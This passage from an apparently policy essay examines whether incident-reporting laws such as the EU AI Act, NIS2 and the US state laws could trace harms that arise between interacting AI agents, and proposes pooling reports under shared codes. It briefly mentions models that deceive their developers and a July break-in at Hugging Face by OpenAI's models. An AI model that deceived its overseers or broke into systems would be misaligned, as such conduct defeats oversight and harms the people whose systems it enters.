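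They should also record who could block each action. The American council had the legal power it needed and stopped using it, while the British committee had to wait for the Treasury. If most of the delays came from waiting for a minister to agree, a new AI body would need the authority to designate suppliers itself, with a right of appeal for the companies. If independent bodies delayed just as long, a stronger mandate would not help much, and legislators would do better to write some limits into law that take effect automatically once dependence on a single model passes a set level.

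## Who holds the facts, and can they be pooled?

Even a legal limit would rely on facts now scattered among the companies that build AI agents, rent them out and use them. Governments have begun to require reports when something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. A hypothetical incident shows how much these laws would reveal about a failure between systems.

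### A late delivery

A hospital's agent notices that a drug for preventing blood clots will run out in two days, so it marks its order urgent. The wholesaler's agent normally sends an order in one parcel from a central warehouse, which takes a day. To speed up urgent orders, it splits them among the three nearest warehouses. Two of these send their parcels that evening, but the third has to restock and takes four days. The courier's agent saves fuel by holding parcels for the same address until the whole order has arrived. The first two parcels therefore sit in a depot while the hospital runs out of the drug, and as a result one patient dies and three become seriously ill.

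Each agent did what its owner wanted. Nobody can explain the death from one company's records. The hospital knows the drug came late, the wholesaler knows two parcels left within hours, and the courier knows it delivered a complete order in one trip.

### Who would have to report it

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
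| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Model developers, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | Organisations in essential and important sectors, to a national authority or response team | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 15 days |
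| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours |

Article 73 would probably not apply, though it looks the most promising. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk because of its purpose. Its list of high-risk purposes includes ranking emergency patients and screening job applicants, but not ordering stock, packing parcels or planning van routes.

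Suppose the hospital's agent also ranked emergency patients, so that Article 73 did apply to it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the hospital should tell the agent's provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. The provider would then have to decide whether its system had caused the death. In the draft, an incident or malfunction is a cause, even if indirect, if the harm would not have happened without it. All three agents' actions would meet that part of the test, because a different rule in any one of them would have got the drug there in time.

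The provider could still conclude that it had nothing to report, because the hospital's agent marked low stock as urgent, as planned. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, with examples such as misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

The causation test works less well for correlated behaviour. If twenty funds' agents all sell at once and the price crashes, it would probably have crashed even if any one of them had not sold, so none of the sales would count as a cause.

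The other EU rules would not fill the gap. The developer of the model behind the three agents would have seen only ordinary requests. NIS2 covers events that compromise data or network services, and a parcel stuck in a depot compromises neither. The hospital would probably report the death to a health authority as harm from a late delivery.

For AI that manages electricity, water or digital infrastructure, the draft guidance limits Article 73 reporting to breaches of fundamental rights, because companies already report other incidents under NIS2 or similar laws. It makes a similar exception for some financial AI. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it sends many of the most important reports to authorities that may have no reason to ask whether an AI agent was involved.

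The American laws are narrower still. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only developers of frontier models have to report, so California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply to the hospital, the wholesaler or the courier.

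### The delay to Article 73

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July. The law's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment does not explicitly postpone Article 73, but a duty to report on high-risk systems can have little practical effect before the definition of those systems applies.

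Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installed its agent in November 2027 and never had it redesigned could remain exempt indefinitely.

The duty on developers of the most powerful models does not depend on that definition. They must update a report every four weeks until the incident is over and send a final version within 60 days of its resolution, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, says OpenAI disclosed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, and argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably was not reportable under the American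 state laws.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to a press report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission probably would not have needed to ask for the number if it had received a full set of reports. Its questions were also about the developers' own models, whereas in the late delivery the developer had no part in the decisions that mattered.

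### The criticism that the law expects one culprit

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft guidance assumes only one system will contribute to an incident, and that it focuses on single events when harm may build up over many small ones. They want the guidance to recognise failures that arise from interactions between systems, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report them.

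The criticism is right about the practical effect but slightly too strong about the wording, because the draft's causation test does not limit a harm to one cause. Better evidence is the Act's definition of a "widespread infringement", which a provider must report within two days if it is also a serious incident. One version of the definition covers simultaneous breaches in at least three countries, but only if "the same operator" commits them. Three companies whose agents together caused the same harm would not meet that version.

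Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, concentrates on where the reports go. Model developers report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems to national authorities, and each describes only what appears in its own logs. (Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which would have to file some of these reports.)

The July amendment complicates the reporting routes further. A company that developed both a high-risk system and the model inside it will generally report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the company is based. Other providers report to the country where the harm occurred. If a French hospital used an agent from an Irish company that had trained its own model, and the wholesaler used an agent from a small firm that rented its model, the Irish company's report could go to Brussels and then Dublin,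 while the small firm's went to Paris. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so both reports would eventually reach the same institution, but somebody there would still have to notice that a death and a split order were connected.

The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk come closest to an official answer. According to Nugteren, they treat several components that together influence a high-risk decision as one system, including linked agents. A company therefore could not escape the rules by dividing a hiring tool into five harmless-looking agents. But the guidelines cover components that serve one high-risk purpose, and the hospital, the wholesaler and the courier each had a separate purpose.

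Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop a procedure for investigations that involve several providers, starting with voluntary trials. Even with all the logs, finding the cause could be hard. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a team's failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Current models would probably do better, but the experiment assumed that an agent was at fault in each failure, and no agent was at fault in the late delivery.

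### What anyone can count

Some facts are available even though no law requires anyone to disclose them. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that let it read a file, send an email or make a payment, and developers publish many of them openly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 of these tools to see what agents could do. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers bundle them into packages called MCP servers.

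Stein searched two public websites, found 73,338 possible servers and used an AI model to discard those that were not genuine or did not clearly list their tools, which left 19,388. The model then sorted the tools by the kind of work they support and by whether they only read information, analyse it or change something. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with the model on 78% of the broad work categories. Stein also matched 3,854 servers to monthly download counts.

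Action tools, which change something, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance had far more action tools than Stein expected for work with such serious consequences. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

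That is growth of about 34 times, but the total number of tools grew about 36 times over the same period, so payment tools spread roughly as fast as tools in general. A regulator might still care more about the absolute number of payment tools, because each new way for an agent to move money adds to what the regulator must supervise.

The Bank of England worked with the institute on this monitoring. It costs little, needs nobody's permission and can give early notice. For example, developers published an unofficial calendar tool months before the big AI companies added one to their own products.

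The method misses a lot, including private tools, which a bank or hospital is likely to use for its most sensitive work. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent used it. General-purpose tools are a growing problem, because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a holiday or transfer savings. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them.

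For failures between systems, the most important omission from the data is how the systems are linked. The data could show that tools for ordering stock were spreading, but not which hospital's agent dealt with which wholesaler's, or which model either used. Other voluntary data wouldn't explain the late delivery either, but it would help with other questions. For example, a supervisor can estimate how alike agents behave from platforms' trading totals.

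### Who finds the cause afterwards

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 began when the company sent out a small file to help its security software recognise attacks. The software expected 21 pieces of information but received only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files never used the 21st. The new file did, so the software read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already failed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

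CrowdStrike published its own account of the cause 18 days later. The cause was unusually easy to find, because the crashed computers all ran one company's software and had received the same file. A committee of the US Congress questioned a CrowdStrike executive, and the US transport department looked into how Delta Air Lines had treated stranded passengers. The best-known estimate of the cost to large American companies, $5.4 billion, came from the insurance firm Parametrix. No public body had the job of finding out why so many essential services depended on one supplier, or which of them could not carry on without it.

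The outages of November 2026 were harder to interpret. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyber attack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

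They may well have been right, since a cluster like this could be a coincidence. If large outages happen independently, at an average of one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%.

The outages could also have a common cause without being directly linked. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs, while Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. If several of the other outages had also followed rushed repairs, each organisation could truthfully have described a separate internal fault. To check for a common cause, someone would have had to compare what each organisation had changed in the days before its outage.

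No authority appears to have had that task. The aviation agency answered for its own network, bank regulators oversee JPMorgan Chase, and Apple has no comparable regulator. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency comes closest, because it coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure across sectors. But it focuses mainly on attacks and has little power to make companies hand over records of outages that no attacker caused. A statement that there is no evidence of a link means little unless someone has searched thoroughly for one, and nobody had a clear duty to do so.

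### What accident boards can do

The United States once had a body that could have looked into something similar, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, with members from government and the technology industry. The board completed three reviews, including one in 2024 that blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese break-in to officials' email. It never reviewed the CrowdStrike failure. The department dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

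The board had weaknesses even before that. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, its members had other jobs, and some worked for competitors of the companies under review. It also existed only because of a presidential order and a department's decision, so officials could end its work without asking Congress.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water, has a stronger legal basis. Congress made it independent of the transport department. It can demand evidence but cannot make rules or impose fines, and the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. The law also keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes.

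Investigators like these have found failures between systems. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Equipment on the two planes detected the danger and instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller, who could not see those instructions, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, so both planes were descending when they collided.

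German investigators found that the warning equipment had worked as designed, but that the rules on whether pilots should obey it or a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow the equipment. This is a less clear example than the late delivery, because the controller was working alone and some of his systems were switched off for maintenance. But no airline, equipment maker or control centre could have worked out the whole sequence of events from its own records.

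Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had almost collided after a similar conflict between equipment and controller. The lesson from that near miss did not reach everyone in time, which is a strong argument for collecting reports of near misses as well as disasters.

An accident board for AI agents would lack some of these advantages. Everyone knows when two planes have collided, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders. The death in the hospital would look like a supply problem, and the courier might delete its routing logs within a week. The board would need rules requiring companies to keep such logs. It could investigate only a few cases, so it would be best suited to large or puzzling failures, while somebody else looked for patterns among the small ones.

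### Objections to pooling

To protect trade secrets such as supplier lists, companies could anonymise and combine their reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for AI developers. This would work for counting incidents, but not for explaining the late delivery, because an investigator could not connect three anonymous reports.

A shared code would be better. The hospital, the wholesaler and the courier all have the same order number. Each could use a common secret key to convert it into a code, then send only the code, the time and a short description of the problem. Matching codes would show that the reports concerned one order, and an official could then ask all three for details. The companies would have to trust any organisation that held the key, because it could test guesses about what a code stood for. Where agents share no order number, investigators would need an agent identity that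 several platforms recognise.

The same method answers much of the privacy objection. An investigator doesn't need to know which patient needed a parcel to discover that it waited four days. The consolidated audit trail of American share trading already works without customers' names. Investigators would need medical records in some cases, such as a wrong diagnosis, but only after a match had given them a reason to ask.

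A central store would also attract attackers. A full map of which hospitals and power companies depend on which model would show them where one attack could do the most damage. Companies could keep the detailed records themselves and send only codes and times to the centre, which would leave much less to steal but make investigations slower. Attackers can guess the largest model providers without a map, so the less obvious dependencies need the most protection.

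The number of false alarms depends partly on how many pairs of reports are compared. Suppose companies file 10,000 reports a year and software compares every pair, or about 50 million pairs. If one in 100,000 unrelated pairs looks connected by chance, staff will face about 500 false matches a year. If the software compares only reports about the same day, there are about 137,000 pairs, and staff can expect one or two false matches a year. But it would then miss an error that passed from company to company once a night.

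Some American state laws also hinder pooling by restricting officials from sharing what they learn about developers' internal use of models, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement. Pooling facts across sectors within one country would need similar permission, with clear limits on how officials could use those facts.

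### Fifty old failures

Researchers could find out how much pooling would help by studying 50 past failures that involved automated systems at two or more companies, using court files, insurance claims and the companies' own accounts. For each failure, they would check whether every company had reported it to some authority, whether the reports had anything in common that software could match, and whether an expert with all the logs could establish the cause.

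If all the companies had filed reports in 40 of the 50 cases, and nobody had connected them, authorities could gain a lot by pooling what they already receive. If that had happened in only five cases, new reporting duties would have to come first. If experts could not find the cause in most cases even with complete logs, better information would help little, and governments would do better to change how the systems depend on one another. The sample would favour failures that somebody had already traced across companies, so the researchers should add a random selection of incidents that each company had recorded as its own.
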